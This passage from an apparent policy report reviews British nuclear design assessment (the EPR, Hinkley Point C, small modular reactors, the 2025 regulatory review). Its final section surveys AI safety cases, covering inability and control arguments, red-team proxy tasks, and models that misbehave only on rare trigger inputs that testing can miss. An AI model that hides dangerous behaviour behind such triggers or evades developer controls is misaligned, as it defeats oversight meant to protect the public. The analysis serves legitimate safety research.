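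A similar problem arose at Japan Steel Works, another supplier. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2023) describes an inspection, also rated amber, in which ONR examined how the manufacturer Framatome was checking the Japanese company's information, whether the stored test samples were reliable, and what further tests might restore confidence in the forgings. ONR's specialists considered the progress of independent tests before recommending installing the vessel.

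During GDA, ONR had made the choice of a competent steelmaker an Assessment Finding because it judged that much of the later quality would depend on it. ONR was right to put it there, since reviewers cannot tell from a design that a supplier will falsify a certificate several years later.

### Damaged fuel at Taishan

Taishan, in southern China, was the first power station to operate EPRs. By February 2022, one of its two reactors had been shut down for more than six months because fuel rods had cracked after a single operating cycle, according to Electrical Review's *Should the Taishan nuclear plant shutdown worry UK regulators?* (2022). The rods are sealed metal tubes that contain the uranium, and a cracked rod releases radioactive gas into the cooling water.

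The press coverage does not establish the cause. Salisbury CND's *Possible Generic Fault may affect Hinkley C*, a campaign group's copy of news reports, includes a whistleblower's allegation that the reactor vessel's design was responsible. It also quotes an industry source who expected the vessel to prove safe but thought the design might need changes.

Whether GDA could have caught the problem depends on which explanation is right. If water flowing through the vessel shook the fuel too much, inspectors could have questioned the flow calculations and asked for tests on a scale model, though those tests might not have reproduced the wear that builds up over a year or more in a real core. If the cause was a badly made batch of fuel, the design documents would have contained no sign of it.

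The damage emerged only when the reactor ran. ONR had accepted the EPR in 2012, before any EPR had operated. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*, the government said that ONR was working with foreign regulators to understand the problem and would use the lessons at Hinkley. ONR can do this because Hinkley has yet to load fuel, whereas the operator of the first reactor of a new type has no earlier plant to learn from.

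### The dispute over 7,000 design changes

In January 2024, EDF announced that Hinkley would cost more and take longer. The project's newsletter said that EDF had made 7,000 changes to adapt the design to British regulations, "adding 35% more steel and 25% more concrete". EDF did not name a regulator, but newspapers increasingly blamed ONR.

In its *Hinkley Point C project update* (2024), published the same month, ONR did not accept that its requirements were the main reason for the extra steel and concrete. After The Times repeated the accusation that September, ONR (2024) announced that its staff had analysed the changes in detail, and it published the full review in October.

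The reviewers could not identify the 7,000 changes individually. They believed that about 5,000 dated from the basic design work of 2014–2018 and another 2,000 from the detailed design in 2019. NNB GenCo had no breakdown of the 5,000. It classed 7% of the changes in the detailed phase as significant, which would be about 140 of the 2,000, some of them because of their cost rather than their effect on safety. Small changes typically affected only documents.

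The table separates the causes as far as the review allows.

| Cause | Examples | Known size |
|---|---|---|
| GDA | The non-computerised backup, monitoring of fire doors, protection against floods after Fukushima | 82 agreed changes; ONR estimates that the resulting building changes added less than 5% to concrete and steel |
| Other regulators | Matters under the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive | No figures |
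| The site | Foundations, ground conditions, local buildings | No figures |
| The developer | Improvements learned from other EPR projects | No figures |

The 82 GDA changes equal only about 1% of 7,000, but this understates their importance. Adding the backup counts as one change, yet it would have required changes to many later drawings. Concrete quantities are more informative. NNB GenCo told ONR that the main construction contract needed 21% more concrete than the company had estimated in 2010. If ONR's estimate of less than 5% is correct, GDA accounts for less than a quarter of that increase.

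The causes in the table overlap. When NNB GenCo designed the cooling for the enlarged safeguard buildings, it had to allow for ONR's requirements, extreme temperatures at Hinkley and climate change.

ONR was reviewing its own conduct, and it admitted that it could not compare Hinkley with Flamanville like for like. ONR's figures are still more useful than EDF's, because ONR explained how it arrived at them and EDF published only totals. On this evidence, GDA led to some of the most expensive changes at Hinkley, but it probably did not cause most of the extra concrete. The available figures are not sufficient for a similar calculation for steel.

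ONR also pointed out that EDF and AREVA had never argued that the cost of any change was grossly disproportionate to its benefit, even as the costs became clearer. That does not prove that every change was worth its cost. Fingleton's 2025 review of nuclear regulation found that much of the industry had little financial incentive to challenge disproportionate decisions. A developer may also prefer an expensive change to a long argument with the regulator whose consent it needs at the next hold point.

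### The expired acceptance and Sizewell C

The EPR's DAC reached its ten-year limit in December 2022, and ONR does not appear to have renewed it. To renew a DAC, a vendor must review its safety case as thoroughly as an operator reviews an existing plant, and may have to make improvements that have become reasonably practicable. EDF had little reason to do this because ONR was already regulating Hinkley through its site licence, and EDF's next British project could use something better than the original GDA documents.

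That project is Sizewell C in Suffolk, which will also have two EPRs. Its developer plans to save time and money by copying Hinkley's design. Exley, who works for ONR, considers Hinkley's site-specific safety report more relevant to Sizewell than the generic report from GDA. Sizewell C's staff have full access to the Hinkley report. The Hinkley design already includes the new ventilation, the metal insulation and the extra barriers around the fuel pool.

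Although the company copied the design, it still had to meet ONR's other requirements. It applied for a site licence in June 2020. ONR's *Sizewell C Licensing* (2022) reports that ONR was satisfied with the site and with the company's ability to run the project, but that two obstacles remained. The company did not yet have secure rights to the land, and an agreement between its shareholders gave its parent company control over important safety policies, which a licensee must control itself.

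Both matters were settled by May 2024, when ONR (2024) announced that it had granted the licence. ONR had told the company in 2022 that permission to pour the first nuclear concrete would require substantial further analysis in some technical areas, even though the reactor was familiar by then.

Copying the design could put any undiscovered fault in four British reactors instead of two. Hinkley's engineers are also still making changes. ONR inspected how NNB GenCo identifies and tracks design changes during installation and commissioning, and rated it green in *Hinkley Point C* (2026). Sizewell C's engineers will have to decide whether to adopt each change, and whether it is still safe at a site with different ground and coastline.

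## Faster review for small and novel reactors, 2019–2026

The first four completed assessments each took about five years or more, and all dealt with large water-cooled reactors. By the late 2010s, companies were proposing reactors small enough to build largely in factories, and some wanted to cool them with gas or liquid metal. In October 2019 the regulators published new guidance for GDA. The Office for Nuclear Regulation said the main reasons for the change were the likely arrival of these designs and the lessons of earlier reviews.

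The industry calls the smaller water-cooled designs small modular reactors, or SMRs. Designs with unusual coolants or fuels are advanced modular reactors.

### Three steps instead of four

ONR reissued its guidance in August 2024. It gives an indicative time for each of the three steps, on the assumption that the vendor's documents are complete and arrive on schedule:

- Step 1, initiation, takes 12 months. The vendor and the regulators agree what the assessment will cover, and the vendor looks for gaps between its documents and British expectations.
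- Step 2, fundamental assessment, takes 12 months. Inspectors look for "showstoppers", problems that could rule the design out.
- Step 3, detailed assessment, takes 24 months. Inspectors sample the evidence in depth and decide whether to accept the design.

The four-year total is shorter than any completed review, but six months longer than the Health and Safety Executive expected in 2008. The more important change is that a vendor now has to check its safety documents against British regulators' questions in the first year and explain how it will fill any gaps. Westinghouse spent years discovering that a safety report based on American documents did not answer those questions.

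Before each new step, the vendor and ONR both carry out a readiness review. ONR checks that the vendor has finished the previous step, can supply the documents for the next one and has enough capable staff. It also checks that its own inspectors are ready. If the review finds serious deficiencies, the vendor must correct them before continuing.

All the technical topics move forward together because they depend on one another. For example, civil engineers cannot judge a floor properly until they know the weight and position of the equipment on it. If the equipment design is six months late and inspectors assess the floor anyway, the vendor may later have to redesign the floor. But moving the topics forward together means that one late topic can delay more than 20 others. ONR may also move its specialists to other work during a delay, which can make the delay longer.

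This rule is stricter than the one ONR applied to the AP1000, when inspectors went ahead with Step 4 using a safety report they already knew was weak.

### Getting into GDA

A company can get advice before it applies. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Early regulatory engagement for new nuclear projects*, a joint guide with the environmental regulators, describes three levels of contact. The company pays for all three. The first is a one-day meeting, which every company must have before going further. The second is a series of up to ten workshops. The third is a preliminary design review, in which the company submits documents on up to six topics and the regulators comment on each within four weeks.

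The regulators advise companies to choose the topics that pose the greatest risk to the project. For instance, a vendor with an unusual fuel could submit its plan for testing the fuel before spending several years on the tests. The regulators do not expect to support every company beyond the first day. A good preliminary review does not mean that a design is ready for GDA or will pass it.

An inspector who has given early, favourable advice on a test plan may find it awkward to reject the results. The regulators keep written records of these meetings, so a later inspector can at least see what advice the company received.

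The government controls entry to GDA. Under the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Entry to Generic Design Assessment for Advanced Nuclear Technologies* (2022, revised April 2026), applicants submit four plans, covering their programme, staff, finances and security. A panel from the department and the regulators scores each plan from 1 to 5, and an application needs at least 3 on every plan. Ministers then decide, after considering advice on national security and on whether the regulators have enough staff. An unsuccessful company must wait six months before reapplying.

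The four scores measure whether the company can get through the review, not how safe the reactor is. That information would have been useful for some of the earlier vendors. The test also makes future acceptance rates even harder to interpret, because the least prepared companies will never enter the assessment. Once a design enters, the regulators alone decide whether to continue the assessment and what to conclude.

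### What ONR will agree to assess

Every earlier vendor that finished GDA had sought a Design Acceptance Confirmation (DAC) for a complete plant. The new process also allows narrower assessments, as long as ONR considers them "meaningful". The table summarises the examples in ONR's guidance.

| What the vendor proposes | What ONR would probably do |
|---|---|
| A complete, well-developed plant | Assess it in three steps, with a DAC possible |
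| One reactor from a group, ignoring how the reactors affect each other | Assess it in three steps, but issue only a GDA statement |
| A complete plant that is still a concept | Assess it in two steps and issue a GDA statement |
| Part of a plant that relies on important systems outside the assessment | Decline |
| A single safety system, such as the control technology | Decline |

ONR would decline a vendor's reasonable request for an early opinion on the most unusual safety system in its design, because it could not judge that system without knowing what the rest of the plant requires of it. In the dispute over the EPR's computers, for example, HSE objected partly to the connections between two systems, which a review of either system alone could have missed.

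The rule about groups of reactors matters for small designs, because an operator may put many of them on one site. If each of 12 reactors has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of a serious accident, and the accidents are independent, the site's chance of at least one is about 1 in 830,000 per year. But an earthquake or a fire in a shared building could damage several reactors at once, and an assessment of a single reactor would not include that risk.

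ONR also considers whether the design is mature enough. If too much is undecided, inspectors' questions can turn into design advice, and the inspectors may end up judging their own ideas.

### Stopping after Step 2

A vendor can agree in advance to stop after Step 2 and receive a GDA statement, which is a much weaker result than a DAC. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Generic Design Assessment Step 2 Statement for the Rolls-Royce SMR* records that ONR had found no significant issue that might prevent it from issuing a DAC or permitting construction. A buyer can infer from such a statement that inspectors have looked for fundamental problems and found none, but most of the detailed evidence is still to come.

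At this stage, ONR records any shortfalls as Regulatory Observations or Regulatory Issues, not as Assessment Findings or GDA issues. The vendor can propose a plan for resolving each one. If any remain unresolved after GDA, the future licensee must resolve them before nuclear construction starts. ONR would also have to carry out a site-specific assessment equivalent to Step 3.

A two-step GDA therefore saves time early on by moving detailed work into a later project. That can suit a vendor building its first plant abroad that expects to have better evidence in a few years. It is a poor choice for a customer that wants a firm price, because a Step 2 statement gives the customer much less to rely on than a full assessment, and the EPR needed substantial redesign at Hinkley Point C even after a full one.

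### The Rolls-Royce SMR

The Rolls-Royce SMR was the first small reactor to enter GDA and the first design to follow the three-step process. It is a 470-megawatt pressurised water reactor, with about the same output as some older full-scale power stations. The vendor's main innovation is its plan to make most of the plant in factories and assemble it on site.

According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Generic Design Assessment of the Rolls-Royce SMR* (2024), no regulator had previously reviewed the design, unlike the four that earned a DAC. ONR could not use another country's analysis, and the vendor was still developing the design during the review. But Rolls-Royce SMR could design for British requirements from the start, without the expense of changing a finished French or Japanese plant.

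Step 1 ended in April 2023 and Step 2 in July 2024. During Step 2, inspectors sampled more than 900 documents across 21 topics. They raised no Regulatory Issues and two Observations, one about the development of the safety case and one about the probabilistic safety analysis, the estimate of how often accidents would happen. ONR was satisfied with the vendor's approach to reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), but it could not judge whether the design had achieved this until it was more mature.

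Inspectors raised more questions in Step 3, as they should when they move from claims to evidence. By September 2025 the Office for Nuclear Regulation had reached Observation 14, *Cyber Security assessment submissions* (2025). Another Observation, on faults in the equipment that moves and stores fuel, pointed out that the vendor had mainly analysed faults that begin while the reactor is at power, and that its work on the used fuel pool was less developed. Jones and colleagues had reported this gap, among others, in earlier vendors' safety cases. The vendor still left the work until late, although it had designed for Britain from the start and the lessons of four reviews were in print.

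Published end dates for the assessment differ. NucNet's March 2026 news report, *Small Modular Reactors*, gave August 2026. ONR's 2024 report gave December 2026, after 57 months, which was nine months longer than the indicative total. Both dates now look too early for the whole process. In July 2026, the Environment Agency's *Regulating modular nuclear reactors* announced that the public consultation would start in February 2027. The agency considers the responses before it decides, so its Statement of Design Acceptability (SoDA) cannot come until later in 2027. ONR could in principle finish its own part first.

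The Rolls-Royce SMR project is moving ahead while GDA continues. The government chose the design in June 2025 and later picked Wylfa, where Hitachi had abandoned its ABWRs, for the first three units. Rolls-Royce SMR signed a contract for site-specific design in April 2026, and World Nuclear News' *Prototype aseismic bearing completed for Rolls-Royce SMR* (2026) reports that a final investment decision should follow in 2029. That leaves time for GDA to finish before the largest sums are committed, although changes will become more expensive as the site design advances.

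The same article describes a prototype support for the bearings that will protect the reactor building from earthquakes. The contractor, Skanska, used the prototype to prove that it could make the concrete supports in a factory. The prototype is useful evidence about manufacturing, but inspectors need different evidence to judge how the bearings would behave in an earthquake.

### The other designs in December 2026

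Four more small or novel designs have entered the new process or won permission to do so.

| Design and vendor | Type and electrical output | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rolls-Royce SMR, Rolls-Royce SMR Ltd | Pressurised water, 470 MW | In Step 3 since August 2024 |
| BWRX-300, GE Vernova Hitachi | Boiling water, 300 MW | Two-step assessment finished in December 2025 |
| SMR-300, Holtec | Pressurised water, 320 MW | Two-step assessment finished in March 2026 |
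| Natrium, TerraPower | Sodium-cooled fast reactor, 345 MW | Started GDA in June 2026 |
| Xe-100, X-energy | Helium-cooled, 80 MW per reactor | Accepted for GDA in September 2026, with preparations for Step 1 under way |

The BWRX-300 is a smaller descendant of the ESBWR, which left GDA in 2008. The BWRX-300's vendor sought only a Step 2 statement. In July 2026 the developer SGE announced plans to build 14 of the reactors in Britain (Patel, 2026, *SGE Bids to Build 14 BWRX-300 SMRs Across the UK*). Each site would still need the detailed assessment that the vendor left out of GDA.

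Holtec originally applied with the SMR-160, according to the Environment Agency's *GDA Step 2 of the Holtec SMR-300 design* (2026), then replaced it with the larger SMR-300. The Environment Agency's *Holtec small modular reactor completes nuclear regulators design assessment* (2026) announced the end of the assessment on 31 March 2026. Less than three months later, Holtec and EDF proposed building up to four of the reactors at Cottam in Nottinghamshire, according to World Nuclear News' *Holtec and EDF submit UK SMR project proposal* (2026). A Step 2 statement was evidently enough for the companies to propose the project, but they will need much more before they can build.

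Natrium combines a sodium-cooled reactor with tanks of molten salt that store heat. It began GDA in June (World Nuclear News, *TerraPower’s Natrium reactor begins UK GDA process*, 2026). The Xe-100 is further behind in GDA but has a definite first site. On 3 December the government endorsed a plan by X-energy and the energy company Centrica to build up to 12 of the reactors at Hartlepool (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Next generation nuclear project endorsed*, 2026). The endorsement opens talks on finance (Patel, *X-energy and Centrica Secure First UK Advanced Nuclear Pipeline Endorsement*, 2026) but does not replace any safety approval.

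### When the reactor is not cooled by water

ONR has decades of experience with water-cooled reactors from Britain and abroad, so it can ask why a new one lacks a feature that others have. This is harder with Natrium or the Xe-100, because fewer comparable plants exist and some of the usual questions do not apply.

Britain has some relevant experience. Most of its older nuclear power stations used carbon dioxide as the coolant and graphite to slow the neutrons, and one of them still operates at Hartlepool. British engineers also ran sodium-cooled reactors at Dounreay in Scotland until 1994. But the Xe-100 uses helium and a different form of fuel, and many of the people who ran the Dounreay reactors have retired.

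#### Does the reactor need a containment building?

In a typical water-cooled reactor, a broken pipe can release a great deal of high-pressure steam, so a strong, airtight containment building holds the steam and any radioactive material in it. The Xe-100 relies mainly on its fuel to retain radioactive material. Each grain of uranium has several thin coatings, including one of silicon carbide, that are meant to do this even at very high temperatures. The vendor can therefore argue that the reactor does not need a conventional containment.

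American regulators had to decide whether to consider such an argument at all. In 2018 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agreed that a reactor without water cooling could use a "functional containment", a set of barriers that together keep radioactive releases within limits. Reviewers can then assess how well the barriers perform rather than whether the reactor has a particular kind of building. British law already allows this kind of argument.

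The evidence then has to come from the fuel. An Xe-100 contains roughly 220,000 balls of fuel, each with about 18,000 coated grains, or around 4 billion in total. Even if only one grain in 100,000 has a defective coating, 40,000 can leak. The designer can allow for that number, but not for a much larger one caused by a manufacturing fault.

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory have tested fuel of this kind in a reactor. In their first major experiment, they tested about 300,000 grains and found no failed coatings. This gives about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, provided that commercial grains resemble the test grains and experience similar conditions. The NRC accepted results from these experiments in 2020, but only for grains that stay within the limits of the tests.

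The remaining risk resembles the one at the Creusot forge, where good results from one piece of steel did not prove that another piece was sound. A British assessment could examine the fuel specification, the test results and the vendor's quality-control plans, but inspectors would still have to monitor the factory.

#### How should engineers deal with sodium?

Sodium coolant carries heat well and stays liquid at normal operating temperatures without high pressure, so a leak does not release a burst of steam. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. TerraPower reduces the risk of a reaction with water by putting molten salt between the sodium and the steam generators.

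Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists, has criticised Natrium for its coolant and its lack of a conventional containment building. He also accused the NRC of rushing its review of the first plant, in Wyoming. NRC staff finished their safety review in December 2025, after about 18 months instead of the planned 27. TerraPower had discussed the design with the NRC for years before applying, so the speed does not necessarily mean the review was careless. The dispute matters in Britain because ONR may have to decide how far to rely on the NRC's review.

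A new type of reactor also makes it harder for ONR to check a vendor's calculations. Computer codes for water-cooled reactors may not work for flowing sodium or a bed of fuel balls, and new codes must be validated against experiments. There may be so few suitable experiments that the vendor and ONR's contractor have to use the same ones, which makes the contractor's check less independent.

### American and Canadian reviews

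American design certification and Canada's vendor design review are the closest foreign equivalents to GDA. They differ mainly in how complete the design must be and in the result's legal effect.

| | Britain: GDA | United States: design certification | Canada: vendor design review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity of the design | Can start incomplete, but a DAC needs detailed evidence | Essentially complete in the areas that affect safety | Can start near the end of the concept stage |
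| Legal force | Not binding, though ONR promises not to repeat accepted work | A federal regulation that largely settles the certified matters | Not binding |
| Example of the time needed | HPR1000: 5 years and 1 month | NuScale: about 6 years from application to certification | BWRX-300: about 3 years |

An American certification gives the vendor much more legal protection. The NRC adopts the design as a regulation and has only limited grounds for reopening the matters that regulation covers. A company that wants to build the reactor can cite the regulation instead of defending the whole design again. But a vendor that improves its reactor may need a new approval.

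NuScale's small reactor shows both how long NRC certification takes and how rigid it is. The company applied at the end of 2016, the NRC staff completed their safety review in 2020, and the certification took effect in early 2023. Although binding, it left three technical matters for a future applicant to resolve, including flow stability in the steam generators, much as the GDA does with Assessment Findings. By then NuScale wanted to sell a more powerful version, which needed a separate approval. The NRC granted it in May 2025 after a review of less than two years, clearly helped by the earlier work on a similar design.

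Canada's review resembles a two-step GDA. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission first checks whether the vendor understands its requirements, then looks for fundamental barriers to licensing. A favourable result does not bind the people who later decide on a licence. The Commission completed both phases for the BWRX-300 in March 2023. It allowed construction of the first one, in Ontario, in April 2025, after a separate review of that project.

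All three systems still require a decision about a real plant, but they differ in how much of that decision they settle in advance. Britain's DAC lies between the other two because it involves a detailed assessment but depends on ONR's promise for its practical value. That promise worked reasonably well for the EPR, where most of the later difficulty came from unfinished engineering rather than from ONR changing its position.

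### The 2025 Nuclear Regulatory Review

Fingleton's taskforce made 47 recommendations in its final report of November 2025, which covered civil and military nuclear regulation, including planning and environmental rules. Among the problems the taskforce identified, excessive risk aversion and oversized safety cases bear directly on GDA.

Risk aversion could persist because of the incentives inspectors and vendors face. The public will blame an inspector who accepts a weak design if an accident follows, but few people notice when an inspector demands an unnecessary pump that somebody else pays for. The vendor may not object either, if arguing would cost more than the pump. Together, decisions that are each sensible for the people making them can make a reactor too expensive to build.

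Oversized safety cases have a similar cause. A company that is unsure what an inspector will ask can protect itself by writing about everything. The review recommended shorter safety cases that concentrate on the main risks. Removing repetition would help inspectors as well as companies. But inspectors sample the detailed evidence to check the claims it supports, so a short case still needs complete records.

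The newest safety case appears to be smaller. Rolls-Royce SMR had supplied more than 900 documents for inspectors to sample by the end of Step 2 and planned more than 1,000 for Step 3, while EDF and AREVA submitted over 3,500 on the EPR. The comparison is rough because one document may be ten times as long as another, and the Rolls-Royce plan dates from 2024, before the review.

#### One body to decide

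The review's largest institutional proposal was a Commission for Nuclear Regulation, which would make the final decision in cases that now involve several regulators and planning bodies. Neither ONR nor the Environment Agency can now make the final decision if their aims conflict.

Suppose an operator can store radioactive water for several months before releasing it. Radioactivity decays during storage, so the public receives a smaller dose, but the workers who inspect and repair the tanks receive a larger one. A single commission could compare the two doses and choose, but two regulators with separate duties may each ask for an improvement in their own area, leaving the operator to find an expensive design that satisfies both.

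The same change would remove a safeguard. A design currently has to satisfy two organisations, and political pressure on one does not automatically change the other's decision. A commission that decides for everybody would need strong protection from ministers and developers, and would have to publish its reasons when it overruled a specialist.

#### Using foreign reviews

The taskforce also wanted British regulators to make more use of assessments from abroad. ONR's 2024 guidance already allows this, but ONR needs access to the foreign regulator's full reasoning, because a published version may be heavily redacted. It also has to check that the foreign review covered the same design, and it may need to talk to the reviewers.

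Relying on another regulator saves the most time when its review was good, but British inspectors cannot know that without doing some checking. Suppose each of two regulators has a 90% chance of finding a certain flaw. The chance that both miss it is 1% if they work independently, but 10% if the second accepts the first one's conclusion. The AP1000 shows the benefit of a second review. After American regulators had finished reviewing the design, ONR found that Westinghouse had not justified its assumptions about condensate return.

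Legal differences also limit the saving. ONR could reuse the tests and calculations from an American review, but the vendor would have to write the ALARP argument separately. The two countries' legal requirements could diverge further if the NRC adopts its 2026 proposal on radiation exposure.

The Xe-100 will test this approach. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026) reports that X-energy expects to use documents the NRC has reviewed, and that the process is expected to take about three years. The NRC has been discussing the design with X-energy since 2018, and in January 2024 Canada's regulator found no fundamental barrier to licensing it.

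#### Decisions within two years

The review recommended that regulators decide on new designs within two years. Britain and the United States had announced the same aim in September 2025, as part of an agreement to share reviews.

The review's proposed general target appears ambitious because it matches what ONR regards as the best case. ONR's guidance puts the greatest possible saving on a full assessment at 50%, which would cut four years to two. ONR considers this possible only for a mature design that a well-established regulator has already assessed against international standards. A new type of reactor whose vendor is still producing the evidence offers fewer opportunities to save time.

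A deadline could still be useful, because it would force vendors to arrive better prepared and make regulators settle minor questions sooner. But regulators have to be able to say "no" or "not yet" when time runs out. If everyone treats the two-year deadline as a promise of acceptance, unfinished matters will probably become Assessment Findings, and the delay will pass to the future licensee.

### What has changed since

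The government accepted the recommendations in principle soon after the review appeared and published its full response in March 2026. ONR could do some of the work without new legislation, starting with its 2026 policy on relevant good practice, its new guide to safety cases and its draft Safety Assessment Principles.

These documents address the right problem, but the new guidance will speed up reviews only if inspectors stop asking for unnecessary material and companies trust them enough to stop supplying it. The best evidence that it works would be a vendor submitting a shorter case and getting a decision sooner, without leaving more problems for the licensee. No design has yet gone through a whole GDA under the new guidance.

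The commission is a larger undertaking, because Parliament would have to change the separate powers it gave ONR and the environmental regulators. Supporters of reform have been impatient with the pace, and Wangmo's 2026 article reported a complaint that the government was "slow walking" the overhaul.

Other critics fear that the reforms will weaken scrutiny. Wildlife organisations, including the Wildlife Trusts, have focused on proposals to change the rules that protect habitats near nuclear sites. They argue that the review exaggerated how much these rules add to project costs. On reactor safety, the main worry is that inspectors who are told to be less cautious, work faster and rely more on foreign reviews will miss faults they would otherwise find.

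That worry is partly justified. Inspectors had to persist to get a proper risk analysis from Hitachi-GE and convincing evidence on condensate from Westinghouse, and a strict two-year limit would have expired before either company finished. But other delays had little to do with careful inspection. Westinghouse stopped work for nearly three years, and vendors repeatedly sent documents that did not answer the question. Reducing these other delays is the safest way to save time, because better preparation can shorten a review without reducing the time inspectors spend on the evidence.

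## Safety cases come to frontier AI, 2023–2026

While Britain's nuclear regulators were trying to make safety cases shorter, some AI developers were writing their first ones. They had begun with safety frameworks, which are less demanding. Anthropic and OpenAI each published one in 2023, listing dangerous abilities to test for and the safeguards each ability would require. Anthropic, for example, promised special protection for a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if the model became able to survive and copy itself on the internet.

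Other companies published their own frontier safety frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

A framework sets rules in advance for all of a company's models, whereas a safety case has to justify one system. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards for any model that correctly answers at least half the questions in a test about biological weapons. A company can comply by reporting a score of 40%. In a safety case, it would also have to explain why a model that scores 40% could not help someone make a weapon.

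### Three proposals from 2024

The first detailed attempt to explain what such a case might contain came from Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*. They divided the possible arguments into four kinds:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe even if nobody restricted it.
- **Control:** the system might be able to cause one, but the developer's restrictions prevent it.
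- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as its developer intends.
- **Deference:** an AI adviser whose judgement is at least as good as a human expert's vouches for the system.

They expected developers to move down this list as models became more powerful.

An inability argument begins with a red team, a group that looks for ways to make the model cause harm. The red team designs "proxy tasks", which are safe to attempt but require abilities that a real attack would also require. Developers then train the model on examples of these tasks, in case it has an ability that ordinary use would not reveal. If the model still fails the tasks, the developers have some evidence that it could not carry out the attack.

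The conclusion depends on six premises, including that this training brings out everything the model can do, that the model will not gain new abilities after release, and that the red team is roughly as inventive as the people who might misuse it. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each premise and they are independent, the chance that all six hold is about 74%. If any premise were false, the developer would no longer have shown that the model was safe, though the model would not necessarily be dangerous.

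Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments, which claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous, as practical and potentially strong, but expected them to fail for very capable systems. This has already happened in cybersecurity. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could no longer make an inability argument and had to rely on safeguards.

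Trustworthiness arguments have a different weakness, because a model may misbehave only in response to rare inputs. If one conversation in a million triggers dangerous behaviour, a developer that tests 10,000 random conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but in 100 million daily conversations, users will trigger it about 100 times.

Clymer and colleagues borrowed widely from older industries. They based their method on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work through how each part of a system could fail and what would happen next. They used a British style of diagram to connect claims with evidence, and a table from aviation that sets a lower maximum probability for worse accidents. They also recommended that AI regulators publish guidelines like ONR's Safety Assessment Principles for judging safety cases. Their recommendations do not mention GDA or a separate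 review of a design.

#### Safety cases as a tool for regulators

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, October 2024) describes how people would use a safety case. A developer would produce the case, an internal or outside reviewer would examine it, and a board or regulator would decide what to do. The developer would have to state the limits of the case. In the paper's example, the case allows for a year of improvements in the tools and prompts people use with the model, and for a certain amount of further training. Beyond either limit, the developer needs a new case.

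Buhl and colleagues thought there was a good argument for making developers justify their own methods instead of following fixed rules, because regulators know less about frontier AI than developers do and rules could soon be out of date. But they acknowledged that judging each case separately takes skilled staff, can produce inconsistent decisions and leaves room for a regulator to do a company favours. They also found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

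One precedent they cited was nuclear power in Britain and the United States, where a regulator must approve a safety case before granting a licence to build or operate a plant. Their comparison covers the decision about a particular plant but leaves out the separate assessment of a generic design.

Both papers gave illustrative examples of an acceptable level of risk. Clymer and colleagues suggested a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during a "deployment window", the period a case covers. Buhl and colleagues used a chance of one in 10 million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If the deployment window lasted a year, the first limit would allow 10,000 times as much risk as the second. Risk can also add up across deployments. If developers released 20 models in a year, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be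 about 2%. Before accepting or rejecting a safety case, a regulator would have to decide what counts as a catastrophe, how much risk to allow over what period, and whether to limit the total across deployments.

#### Approval before training and before release

*Certified Safe* (2024) relates more directly to design assessment, though its model is aviation rather than nuclear power. The US Federal Aviation Administration issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design, which then covers many aircraft. The report proposes similar approval regulation for AI, under which a developer could not legally release a powerful model without a regulator's consent.

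Under this process, a company planning a training run above a certain size would need authorisation before starting. To get it, the company would describe the model, estimate how its abilities would develop and show that its security was adequate. While the company trained the model, the regulator would write a list of requirements for release and the company would plan an experiment to test each one. Afterwards, the regulator would check the results and set conditions for the model's use.

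The report also identifies serious obstacles. Nobody yet knew how to write a complete list of requirements or design reliable experiments to test them, and a company could evade the system by using a model internally without permission.

*Certified Safe* notes, as evidence that approval works, that American commercial aviation had suffered only two deaths since 2010. That figure leaves out the 346 people killed when Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a type the FAA had certified, crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. The FAA had not fully understood how a piece of Boeing's flight-control software worked. Type certification has a very good record overall, but those crashes are the most relevant part of that record for anyone proposing to review software that its developer understands better than the regulator does.

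### Templates and sketches

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, made safety cases one of its research programmes in 2024. Its researchers wrote "templates", which set out an argument for developers to fill in with their own results, and "sketches", which explore how a future argument might work. The best-known template is for an inability argument about cyberattacks. It lists the ways a model could help an attacker and connects each one to proxy tasks, test conditions and results. Anthropic also published three sketches that year.

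Not all safety engineers approved. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York complained that AI researchers had adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. In the cyber template, for example, they found a claim that the system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, followed by evidence but no argument connecting the two. A model's failure to break into a test network may be good evidence, but someone still has to explain why the network resembles a real target.

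Their main objection was that most of this work justified a model only when it was about to be released. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests before its first flight are only part of the argument for its safety. By the same reasoning, an AI developer should be able to explain what it left out of the training data and why it chose one training method over another. The institute's researchers had proposed a separate safety case for the first phase of training, but Feakins and colleagues thought that dividing the argument could hide problems that cross from one phase to the next.

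The comparison with an engine has limits because engineers choose an engine's parts, whereas a developer trains a model and then has to discover what it can do. Testing the finished product will therefore always matter more for AI than for engines. But the criticism is sound for the choices a developer did make, and the developer's records are often the only evidence of why it made them.

Feakins and colleagues also suggested using the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) test to decide when a developer has done enough. They recognised that the harm from human extinction might count as infinite, but thought ALARP would make the problem manageable. ALARP alone would not, because if the harm is infinite, even a tiny reduction in its probability has infinite value, and no safeguard could cost too much. A regulator would have to put a finite value on the harm or set a probability below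 which it required no further safeguards.

#### How much confidence?

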